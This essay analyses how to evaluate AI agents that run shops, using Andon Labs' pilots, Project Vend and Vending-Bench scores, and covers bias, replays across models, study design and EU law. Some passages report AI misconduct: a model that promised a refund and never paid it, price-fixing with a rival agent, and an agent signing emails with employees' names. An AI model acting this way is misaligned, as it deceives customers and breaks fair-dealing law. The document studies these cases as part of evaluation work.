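
People in the target deployment will share some of the beliefs that people in the pilot had about the agent. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs reported earlier that Luna and Mona had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Workers in an ordinary shop would also learn from such leniency that they could arrive late without consequences, so this belief belongs in both *b*ₚ and *b*ₜ and adds nothing to the bias.

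When an agent pays for help, such as the restocking mentioned in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the accounts already include the cost, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

The value of *h*ₜ depends on the target deployment. It would be close to zero for the companies with no human staff that Petersson expects to undercut existing firms (Fortune, 2026), and larger for a chain with an attentive head office.

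### Comparing an older model with a newer one

When a newer model gets better results, it's tempting to credit the model. But if beliefs and help have changed as well, the improvement is

E[*Y*(*a*₂, *b*₂, *h*₂)] − E[*Y*(*a*₁, *b*₁, *h*₁)],

which combines all three changes. As a made-up example, suppose a shop lost $100 a week under an old model and makes $300 a week under a new one. By then the customers have stopped playing tricks and the operator has hired a buyer to check orders. If the old model would have made $250 a week under these easier conditions, the new model is responsible for only $50 of the $400 improvement.

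All three changed between the phases of Project Vend, and Anthropic notes that it adjusted the set-up throughout, so the phases have no clear boundary. For example, the agent that designed merchandise found a way to profit from some kinds of tungsten cube, but this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. Unless the business paid for the machine, part of that profit came from human help.

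The Next Web summed up the two phases as "The commerce gets better and the discernment does not". This describes the results fairly, but a reader could easily take it as a description of the models.

The closest to a fair comparison was at The Wall Street Journal, where the same newsroom tried the older version of Claudius and then the newer one. Both eventually gave everything away, which suggests that more forgiving customers contributed to the newer version's success at Anthropic. But the journalists had a week's practice before the newer version arrived, and they spent little time on ordinary purchases, which the newer version handled best.

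### The sign of each effect

The table assumes that the outcome is profit and that the target deployment lacks the feature in question. A plus means the agent looks more competent than it is, and a minus means it looks less competent.

| What happens in the pilot | Belief or help | Effect on apparent competence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers slack off because they expect the operator to overrule the agent | Belief | − |
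| Workers fix its mistakes without being asked, because they don't take it seriously | Belief | + |
| Workers carry out odd orders because it's an experiment | Belief | + for sensible orders, − for silly ones |
| Customers try to trick it for fun | Belief | − |
| Curious people come in and buy something | Belief | + |
| Suppliers give easy terms because a funded company will pay | Belief | + |
| Suppliers charge more because a funded company will pay | Belief | − |
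| The operator prompts, corrects or blocks the agent | Help | + if the advice is good |
| The operator works for free or pays for mistakes | Help | + |
| The operator imposes rules for the sake of research or publicity | Help | − |

The last row covers cases like the missing price tags at Andon Market, where the founders' involvement probably reduced the shop's sales. The help term in the formula can therefore be negative.

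Some of these biases would change direction if the outcome were something other than profit. One employee told Pirate Wires that he had never had an easier job. That could hurt the shop's takings, but it would make Luna look like an excellent boss in a survey of job satisfaction.

Counting the pluses and minuses won't show which way the overall result is biased, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. An operator needs at least a rough estimate, in money, of the effect in each row.

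### An invented shop

In an invented example, a shop's regular customers bring in a weekly margin of $600 (what they pay minus what the goods cost). People who come because they have read about the AI bring in another $250 a week. The agent gives away $450 worth of goods and discounts each week, so the shop reports a weekly profit of 600 + 250 − 450 = $400.

The operator's staff also do $250 of work that they don't bill to the shop. They correct orders, answer the agent's questions and deal with a broken till. And the operator pays suppliers $100 to cover the agent's mistakes, such as cancelled deliveries.

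In ordinary use, the curious visitors stop coming and the shop pays both costs. That leaves 600 − 250 − 100 = $250, minus whatever the agent gives away.

Nobody knows how much that will be. If people mostly asked for freebies because they knew the shop was an experiment and wanted to see what the agent would do, giveaways might fall to $100. But if the agent gives things to anyone who asks nicely, and ordinary customers ask just as often, giveaways would stay at $450.

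| Weekly amount | Pilot, as reported | Ordinary use, few giveaways | Ordinary use, many giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Curious visitors | $250 | $0 | $0 |
| Giveaways | −$450 | −$100 | −$450 |
| Operator's labour | Not charged | −$250 | −$250 |
| Supplier losses | Not charged | −$100 | −$100 |
| Profit | $400 | $150 | −$200 |

The pilot overstates the shop's profit by $250 if giveaways fall and by $600 if they don't. So the operator knows the direction of the total bias but not whether an ordinary shop would make money. Such a shop would break even if giveaways fell to $250, a drop of about 44%.

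The help inflates the reported profit by $350 in either case, but customers' knowledge of the experiment can raise or lower that figure. This knowledge brought in $250 from sightseers. If giveaways would fall to $100 if customers didn't know, their knowledge also added $350 in giveaways, so it made the agent look $100 worse overall. If giveaways would stay at $450, it made the agent look $250 better. An operator who hasn't measured how ordinary customers ask for discounts can't tell which happened.

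Adding the effects up like this works only if they don't interact. Suppose some of the operator's unbilled work was cancelling absurd discounts before they reached the till. Removing the staff would then cost more than their wages, because tricks that had been harmless would start to succeed. An analyst should then estimate the effects of people's beliefs and the operator's help together, since each effect depends on the other.

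### Reporting a range

The operator could report that the shop made $400 a week, which is accurate but a poor forecast. It could pick a middling figure for giveaways and forecast a small loss of $25, but nothing in the records supports that figure over any other in the range. A better choice is to report *bounds*, the lowest and highest results that fit what the operator knows:

−$200 ≤ ordinary weekly profit ≤ $150.

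The operator should publish the assumptions with the range. This range depends on three assumptions: regular customers will keep spending as they do now, the unbilled work would cost $250, and giveaways will be between $100 and $450. Giveaways could exceed $450 if people share tricks online, and the shop would then lose more than $200.

Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as more data comes in, a range like this would stay about as wide after another year of the same pilot. The extra data would make the $450 average giveaway among people who know about the experiment a more precise estimate, but it wouldn't show what other people would do.

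A different target can move the range. Suppose one supervisor could cover many shops in a chain, cutting the cost per shop from $250 to $50. Ordinary profit would then lie between $0 and $350, and the chain might reasonably go ahead. But this range assumes that a supervisor with less time per shop would catch as many mistakes. If she catches fewer, supplier losses will rise above $100.

Under these assumptions, the range still rules out $400 a week, and even $200. The operator also knows that giveaways are the unknown worth paying to investigate, because a decent estimate of them could determine whether to open a second shop. Halving the uncertainty about supplier losses would make little difference.

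### Replaying the dismissal with seven models

Researchers can separate the agent's influence from that of its surroundings by giving other models the same records and comparing their decisions. After the dismissal in August 2026, Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four models recommended firing the worker every time, and that more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. A user on X then guessed that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, wouldn't fire the worker either. Andon Labs tested it, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

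In the formula, the replays change *a* while keeping the records of everyone else's behaviour fixed. Comparing models requires this, and the phases of Project Vend didn't provide it. The replays also produced 21 decisions from what Andon Labs had called "a single event" in a post quoted by The Star.

Three runs per model aren't many, though. If a model recommends dismissal in all three, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would do so is 29% to 100%. If it recommends dismissal in none of them, the interval is 0% to 71%. These intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Terra and any one of the four consistent models could be due to chance.

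Counting dismissals also hides how close a decision was. When Luna recommended dismissal, it offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. A model that narrowly preferred this alternative and a model that excused everything would both count as not firing the worker.

The pattern across models appears to fit a worry that Petersson expressed to Inc., which Barmann quotes: "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals." But this worker had often been late and had broken other rules, so a capable model might recommend dismissal because it reads the records more carefully, not because it is harsher. Replaying a borderline case, such as a reliable worker whose bus route had changed, would help tell these explanations apart.

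### Replaying the search for a replacement

Andon Labs also used replays to study the hiring that followed. The candidate's record included several warning signs, but the models recommended hiring the candidate in all 21 replays and treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references before hiring anyone.

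The reminder changed the models' procedure much more than their choice. In the shop, Luna gave the candidate a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them, even though it couldn't reach any of their referees. In the replays, 17 of 21 did the same. The candidate was rejected only after Andon Labs made at least one successful reference check a condition of hiring.

This result is useful because here Andon Labs varied the human help as well as the model. A chain that planned to send its AI managers reminders could learn that a reminder may not be enough and that a firm rule works better. But the 21 replays came from seven models, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 different managers would.

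The same approach could address the biggest doubt about the dismissal. Andon Labs could give each model Luna's messages and attendance records week by week, without mentioning the worker or the handbook, and see whether any model brings up the lateness unprompted.

### People in a replay can't react

A replay is most reliable for a single decision, and less reliable when a different decision would have changed what people did next.

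Suppose a stricter model had run Andon Market from the start and given the worker a written warning after the third late arrival. The worker might have started coming on time, found another job, or complained to Andon Labs. In any of these cases, the shop might never have had an employee who had been late 17 times. The replay therefore shows what the stricter model would do if it inherited Luna's problem, which is closer to testing a new manager in her first week than one who has been there for months.

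Staff beliefs also stay fixed in a replay. When the model recommends dismissal, no colleague hears about it and decides to get to work earlier, and nobody asks the operator to overrule it. A replay therefore can't show whether staff would obey a firmer manager more or resent it and leave.

Andon Labs published the case, and newspapers around the world covered it, so a model trained later may have read that Luna eventually recommended dismissal. Anyone who repeats the test should change the details or use an unpublished case.

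### Vending-Bench and its scores

In a simulation, an agent's decisions can have consequences over many months without involving real people. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the simulated year.

Nobody at the operator steps in during the year, so *h* is zero for every model. Every model also faces customers and suppliers who follow the same program. Score differences within a test therefore come from the agents and from luck, which is a big advantage over comparing office pilots.

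| Agent | Balance after a simulated year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | $3,591 | Standard test |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | Standard test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Standard test |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | August 2026 test against other agents' machines |
| A strong human strategy | About $63,000 | Andon Labs' estimate |

The standard scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the score for Claude Opus 5 comes from Vending Times. All of these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, the model named on the counter screen at Andon Market in December.

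The result for Claude Opus 5 isn't directly comparable with the others. Its rivals could email it under pseudonyms, and the agents began to coordinate their prices, which would tend to raise profits. But GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, which would tend to lower profits. Some of the $3,165 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore come from the competition. Even in a simulation, the effect of different conditions can be mistaken for the effect of a better model.

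Claude Opus 4.6 made about 13% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. This suggests there was plenty of room for improvement, but an actual shopkeeper dealing with the same emails and delays over the same year might well make less than $63,000.

### What a simulated customer can't do

A high score can also come from behaviour that would backfire in a real shop. In one run, a simulated customer bought an expired Snickers bar, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund but never paid it. TechRadar reports that the model's reasoning was that "every dollar matters".

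A real customer could dispute the payment with his bank, write a bad review, or stop coming. Suppose he brings in $1 of profit a week, so losing him costs the shop about $50 over a year. Skipping a $2 refund saves the shop money only if the chance that he leaves is below 4%. If a simulated customer isn't programmed to react, the agent saves $2 and its score goes up.

Claude also coordinated the price of bottled water with a rival, which raises the same issue. Real competitors who did this could be investigated and fined. The simulation is good evidence that the model was willing to break a promise or fix a price when it expected to gain, but the model's final balance is weaker evidence that a real business would do well by behaving this way.

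Programmers could make simulated people complain, gossip and retaliate, but they would have to decide how often and how strongly. Dodging refunds would look profitable if they assumed that 2% of customers leave after a missed refund, but not if they assumed 10%. The simulated *b* is an assumption about people, and a pilot is one of the few ways to check it.

Simulated people also do only what somebody has thought of. Anthropic opened a real shop partly because, it wrote, simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". A programmer would be unlikely to include a customer who proposes an illegal onion contract, or a colleague who knows the relevant law and steps in.

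### Narrowing the range with old requests

Replays can still reduce the uncertainty about the invented shop. The operator has a record of every request that led to a giveaway. It could ask several experienced shopkeepers, who don't know what the agent answered, to mark the requests an ordinary customer might have made. If these account for $180 of the $450, ordinary profit would be 250 − 180 = $70 a week.

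The shopkeepers will disagree about some requests, and the operator should forecast a range that reflects their disagreement. If the most suspicious shopkeeper attributes $150 to ordinary customers and the most generous attributes $240, the forecast is a profit between $10 and $100. This range is much narrower than the original and no longer includes a loss.

The operator could also replay the ordinary requests with a newer model. If the newer model refused half of the $180 in giveaways, they would fall to $90 and profit would rise to $160. Because the requests stay the same, this isolates the model's contribution better than waiting to see how the shop does after an upgrade.

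Neither estimate allows for what customers learn. Someone who gets a free drink may ask for two the next day and later bring a friend, while someone who is refused may stop asking or stop coming. The old records contain only customers' reactions to the old agent. The forecast profit is $10 to $100 a week, so it wouldn't take many extra free drinks to turn it into a loss.

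## Designing a pilot whose results carry over

The operator of the invented shop couldn't tell whether the shop would make money because nobody had planned before it opened how to find out the way ordinary customers ask for discounts. A better plan would have cost less than the corrections did. The design choices below are roughly in the order an operator has to make them, and each one takes money or time, or makes the pilot less realistic.

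### Making some of the authority real

An operator who can cancel anything can still give up part of that power, most simply by setting a fixed budget. The operator puts $5,000 a month into an account that the agent controls, and promises not to add more or block a purchase because it looks silly. The promise alone is weak, since a backer who has already put money into a shop often gains by paying a little more. An outside accountant could hold the money instead, with instructions to close the shop when it runs out. The staff's notice pay should be in a separate account, and the operator should tell suppliers that the shop's funds are limited, so that they can ask for payment in advance.

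The operator can also make the staff rota binding, so that once the agent publishes it, it can change only for illness, safety or legal reasons. Staff feel this authority every week, whereas a power to dismiss may never be used. The risk is that the agent makes rota mistakes like Luna's, which closed Andon Market for three days in April 2026. If that happened, the operator would have to accept the lost sales and should still pay staff for the shifts they expected.

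Finally, the operator can publish a list of what humans may overrule, such as illegal or dangerous orders, dismissals and any purchase above $1,000. A barista who has read the list knows that nobody will cancel the agent's order for 120 eggs, so he has a reason to argue with the agent about it.

The pilot's list of decisions to review should match the target deployment's, so a chain that plans to review every large order should do so in the pilot too.

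### Telling people the odds that a decision will stand

An operator can vary what people believe about the agent's power without lying to them, by stating the probability that its decisions will stand and then keeping to it. The idea comes from survey research. In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, which restates their 2007 theory, Carson and Groves (2010) call a question *consequential* if people think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If nothing depends on the answer, any answer is as good as any other, and economic theory can't predict what people will choose. People may also suspect that a question with no consequences has a hidden purpose, which is how demand characteristics work.

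In *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (2004), Carson, Groves and colleagues tested the theory at a sportscard show in Tucson. Groups voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. In some groups, a roll of a ten-sided die then determined whether a yes result would count.

| Chance that a yes result would count | Voters | Voted yes |
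|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

Support stayed close to 45% as long as the vote had some chance of counting, and was about 15 percentage points higher when it had none. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 20% and 100% groups runs from about 19 points lower to 15 points higher, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the odds of a vote counting. An earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor found that the odds did matter, but Carson and colleagues suspect that its participants thought the good might be provided in some other way. *Using ex ante approaches to obtain credible signals for value* supports the main result, since purely hypothetical votes in its field experiment differed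 from real ones and consequential votes didn't detectably differ.

A 20% chance that a decision will be binding is enough for some purposes in a shop, but not all. Voting takes no effort, and the vote matters only if it counts, so even a small chance gives people a reason to vote honestly. Low odds are therefore fine for asking which of two shifts a worker would choose. Getting up on time takes effort whether or not the manager's decision stands. The worker from earlier, who gives up a lie-in worth $15 to avoid an average cost of $30, would still get up if the agent's dismissals stood 80% of the time (an average cost of $24), but not if they stood 20% of the time ($6). To study lateness, the operator needs odds close to those in the target deployment.

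Nobody should roll dice over a dismissal, but a small bonus would work:

1. Each week the agent divides $200 among a shop's staff as it sees fit.
2. When the week is over, someone rolls a ten-sided die in front of them.
3. In one group of shops, the agent's division stands on a 1 or 2. In another group, it stands on any number from 1 to 8.
4. Otherwise, everyone gets an equal share.

The roll happens after staff have worked the whole week, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the odds they expected and what they learned in earlier weeks. Humans help the agent equally in both groups, so the comparison changes *b* in the bias formula but not *h*.

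The equal share also matters because if a cancelled decision gives workers something they want, such as a paid day off, workers will respond to that prize as well as to the agent's authority. In two more groups at the sportscard show, people got the ticket for free if the vote passed and the die roll meant no one had to pay. Support rose to 58% with a 20% chance of a free ticket and to 71% with an 80% chance.

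The main drawback is that rolling dice, which ordinary bosses don't do, reminds everyone that they're in an experiment. Staff may also not believe the odds, so the operator should ask them to estimate the odds, as in the belief questionnaire. If workers in the 80% shops put the figure at 30%, the comparison will understate how much authority matters.

### Adding human managers

A year after the first vending machine, Petersson told Fortune, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right, but none of the six pilots had a human manager running a similar business under the same conditions. A *two-by-two design* adds that comparison. Some shops have an AI manager and others have a human one. In half of the shops in each group, the operator can reverse the manager's decisions, and in the other half the operator has committed to letting them stand. The invented figures below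 are late arrivals per 100 shifts.

| | Operator can reverse decisions | Decisions are binding |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | 17 | 9 |
| Human manager | 8 | 6 |

A pilot like Andon Market produces only the 17. The full design can answer several questions:

| Comparison | What it tells the operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against human, both reversible | What would change if a chain with an active head office replaced its managers | 9 more late arrivals |
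| AI against human, both binding | What would change in a company that leaves its managers alone | 3 more |
| Reversible against binding, both AI | How much a backstop changes lateness under an AI | 8 more |
| Reversible against binding, both human | How much a backstop changes lateness under a human | 2 more |
| The 8 minus the 2 | How much more a backstop weakens an AI than a human | 6 more |

On these figures, most of the AI's apparent weakness as a manager comes from the operator's power to overrule it. A chain that had seen results only from shops where the operator could reverse the AI's decisions might abandon AI managers, when it could have fixed much of the problem by overruling them less.

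The operator must decide whether the human manager works remotely or in the store. A person who manages from home through Slack and security cameras has the same handicaps as Luna, so the comparison isolates the quality of their decisions. But most retailers would be replacing a manager in the store, who can notice an empty shelf or catch a thief. Comparing Luna with that manager is more useful for a business decision, but it must count the manager's salary and the cost of running the model. In either case, a human who knows she's competing with an AI may work unusually hard for a few months.

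### Ordinary people and enough time

The operator should hire through ordinary job adverts, at local wages, and choose a site away from AI companies' offices. It should open without publicity and ask reporters to wait for the results. This is a sacrifice for a start-up, since news coverage brings in customers and perhaps investors. A sign that an AI runs the shop will still attract some curious people, but an ordinary AI-run shop might have the same sign.

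Nobody seems to have measured how long the novelty of an AI-run shop lasts. The Stockholm café was much quieter after six months than in its first weeks, so a pilot of one or two months is probably too short. An operator could run the pilot for a year and count only the last six months. It should choose those months in advance, because someone who has seen the sales figures can declare the novelty over just before a good month. Comparing the shop with human-run shops that open on the same day also helps, since every new shop gets some visitors who never return.

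### Fixing the outcomes and the rules in advance

A shop produces dozens of numbers, and some will look good by luck. If an operator checks ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The operator should therefore choose one main outcome before opening, such as weekly profit after paying for all human help, and publish a dated plan that names it.

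The plan should also state when humans may step in. If Andon Labs had written in April that a person would point out any employee with five unexcused late arrivals in a month, the prompt in August would have been part of the system under test, and a chain could have copied it. The plan should include routine prompts too. Andon Labs used a scheduled message to ask its vending agents to reflect on their goals and actions every day, and an ordinary owner might not think to send one.

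When new models come out during a pilot, keeping the same one for a year makes the results easier to interpret but leaves the operator testing something out of date. An operator with many shops can switch them to the new model in a random order, a few each month, and compare those that have it with those still waiting.

Sometimes the operator will have to break its own rules, for example when the agent has told someone to use a dangerous fridge. The operator should do so at once, record it in the intervention log, and report the results with and without that shop.

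### How many shops it takes

Suppose an operator wants to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in how well staff work under two arrangements. A change that size would move an average worker from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% threshold, the number of workers in each arm (each group under comparison) must be about

*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

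The basic sample-size calculation assumes that workers are independent of one another. People in the same shop share a manager, a location and a mood, so ten of them provide less information than ten workers from ten shops. The *intra-store correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between shops. With *m* workers per shop, the operator must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ. If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each arm needs about 490 workers in 49 shops instead of about 175 independent workers.

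Hiring more people per shop helps surprisingly little. Even with a hundred workers in each, an arm would need 37 shops.

| What the operator wants to detect (0.3 standard deviations) | Shops in total |
|---|---|
| AI against human, averaged over binding and reversible shops | 98 |
| Any two particular cells of the two-by-two design, with all four equally large | 196 |
| Whether a backstop weakens an AI more than a human | About 390 |

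The last comparison needs four times as many shops as the first because it subtracts one noisy difference from another. Few companies today could run a pilot that large. A company that can include a hundred shops should probably still run the full design and treat the last comparison as exploratory.

### What a single shop is still good for

A pilot in a single shop can't detect an effect of this size. Under the assumptions above, about a third of pairs of ten-worker shops would differ by more than 0.75 standard deviations even if their managers were equally good. With three workers per shop, chance differences would be even larger.

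But some claims need only one case. The toilet seat covers prove that an AI manager can place an absurd order and have it go through. A single shop is also a good place to find unforeseen problems and to try out the questionnaire and the log before paying for 98 shops.

One shop also makes many decisions. If a reviewer checked 300 comparable orders and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 1%. This estimate would apply only to orders of that kind from that agent in that shop.

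The operator can run a small experiment by switching arrangements at random. Suppose it randomly picks three of six weeks for binding rotas, and lateness is lower in all three than in any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so if binding rotas made no difference, this would happen by chance 5% of the time. Workers will remember the previous week's arrangement, so blocks longer than a week would be better. Even a clear result would be evidence only about that shop and its staff.

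### Concealment, consent and the law

Some operators will be tempted to hide the backstop so that staff behave as if the agent were fully in charge. Keeping quiet about it is different from lying. Customers don't usually know who covers a shop's losses, and not telling them does no harm. But a worker who is told that an AI can sack him, when a human will review every dismissal, may lose sleep or obey an unsafe order. The results of a gift shop pilot don't justify that, particularly when the operator can honestly vary what he believes by telling him the real odds that a human will overrule the AI.

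In the EU, it is now mostly illegal to hide from people that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers have had to design AI systems since 2 August 2026 so that people learn this from the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The only grace period, for older systems to mark AI-generated content, ended on 2 December 2026.

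The EU's AI transparency rules make an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that this covers only cases with "almost no doubt left".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further for agents that send emails, negotiate or buy things, which should disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. The guidelines aren't binding, but Mona's habit of signing emails with employees' names would be hard to reconcile with them. A Swedish bakery should now learn from the first message that it is dealing with an AI and which company is behind it. Researchers there therefore no longer have the uninformed suppliers that a natural field experiment would need. This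 is a small loss to researchers, because suppliers in an ordinary EU deployment must get the same information.

Research gets only a narrow exemption. For example, the European Commission says a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human may leave out the disclosure. The exemption covers only systems used solely for scientific research, so a café that also sells coffee to the public would struggle to qualify. Testing a product in the real world before launch isn't exempt either.

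The EU AI Act's high-risk rules can cover decisions about staff. Connic's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people before launch. The national authority must approve a test plan, and the test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. If the novelty takes six months to fade, only the second half of the longest possible test is useful.

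Two of Article 60's conditions also affect what the test can measure. People must be able to reverse and disregard the AI's decisions, and participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. An operator could perhaps keep the power to reverse a rota and commit to using it only on listed grounds, but it should get legal advice first. The right to withdraw may act like the panic button in Orne's isolation study, because it gives workers an escape that ordinary employees don't have. It is easier to make an agent's authority binding over stock orders, which raise neither problem. The operator would also need legal advice on whether a particular pilot counts as a test before launch or as ordinary use.

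The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires freely given, informed consent before such a test, which is good practice anywhere. Freely given consent is difficult to get from someone who needs a job. Before the applicant accepts the job, someone other than the hiring manager should explain that an AI will give the instructions, what the researchers will record, and what humans can overrule. The operator can then randomly assign an AI or human manager to those willing to work under either. The operator could offer anyone who refuses the AI a job in a human-run shop and leave them out of the comparison. The researchers can withhold their hypothesis as long as they tell people they're doing so.

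The debriefing should start with the final belief questions. The researcher then explains what the study withheld and why, and offers to delete the participant's data. Telling one shop's staff early could spoil the results at the others, so the operator may want to wait until every shop has finished. Waiting is acceptable only if the withheld information is harmless.

### Why online experiments are a risky substitute

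Studying 98 shops is expensive, so researchers may prefer to pay people online to do dull tasks for an AI boss. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Effort* that such participants could hand most of the work to a language model. They tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, with 20 attempts at each. The models averaged 100% on addition and 94.1% on decoding letters, but only 25% on small Sudoku puzzles. The two best models got 82.5% right across all the tasks and cost under 25 cents per 20 attempts on average. At a typical rate of 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned its user a profit.

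The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show how many participants cheat. Models have improved since then, so the harder tasks are probably less safe now.

Cheating could reverse the result of a study of AI bosses. Suppose an honest participant decodes 12 strings out of 20, and a language model decodes 18.8. If 10% of people under a human boss secretly use a model, the average is about 12.7. If 40% of people under an AI boss do so because they don't take it seriously, the average is about 14.7. The AI would seem to motivate people better because they respected it less and cheated more. Researchers can avoid this by bringing participants into a supervised room or by using physical work such as stacking shelves, which is one advantage of running a pilot in a shop.

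### Data from other people's businesses

The missing shops could eventually come from the waiting list that Andon Labs opened in September 2026 for its platform, Pion. Owners who put their own savings into an AI-run business would have more at stake than an AI company doing research, and their staff and suppliers would have less reason to expect a rescue. There might also be enough of these businesses to compare.

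Such data could make the agents look more capable than they are. The first owners to sign up will probably be enthusiasts who correct the agents' mistakes without recording them. Businesses that fail may be missing from the data, and Andon Labs has a commercial reason to talk about the successes.

A waiting list also makes a fair experiment possible. If more businesses apply than the platform can take, Andon Labs could admit them by lottery and collect the same figures from those still waiting, who would keep their human managers. It would have to count every business that won a place, including those that quit after a week. An outside researcher should hold the data.

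### A reporting checklist

| Item | What the operator should report |
|---|---|
| Target deployment | The later use that the pilot should predict, named before it starts |
| Agent | Model, instructions and tools, with the date of every change |
| Authority | For each type of decision, who proposes, vetoes, carries out and pays |
| Limits | The published list of what humans may overrule, and every exception |
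| Money | Starting budget, later additions, and bills paid from other accounts |
| Participants | How the operator found staff, customers and suppliers, and their links to it |
| Disclosure | What each group heard about the AI, the experiment and the backstop, and when |
| Beliefs | What each group thought, who asked, and at what point |
| Stated odds | The probability that a decision would stand, and how often it did |
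| Human help | The intervention log, including the hours people spent looking for mistakes |
| Comparison | The human-run or differently run shops, or a plain statement that there were none |
| Size | Number of shops and workers, and the smallest effect the pilot could detect |
| Timing | Opening date, measured period, press coverage and the share of returning customers |
| Outcomes | The main outcome named in advance, and all the others |
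| Ethics | Who reviewed the plan, how people consented, and what the debriefing told them |
| Forecast | A range for the target deployment, with the assumptions behind it |
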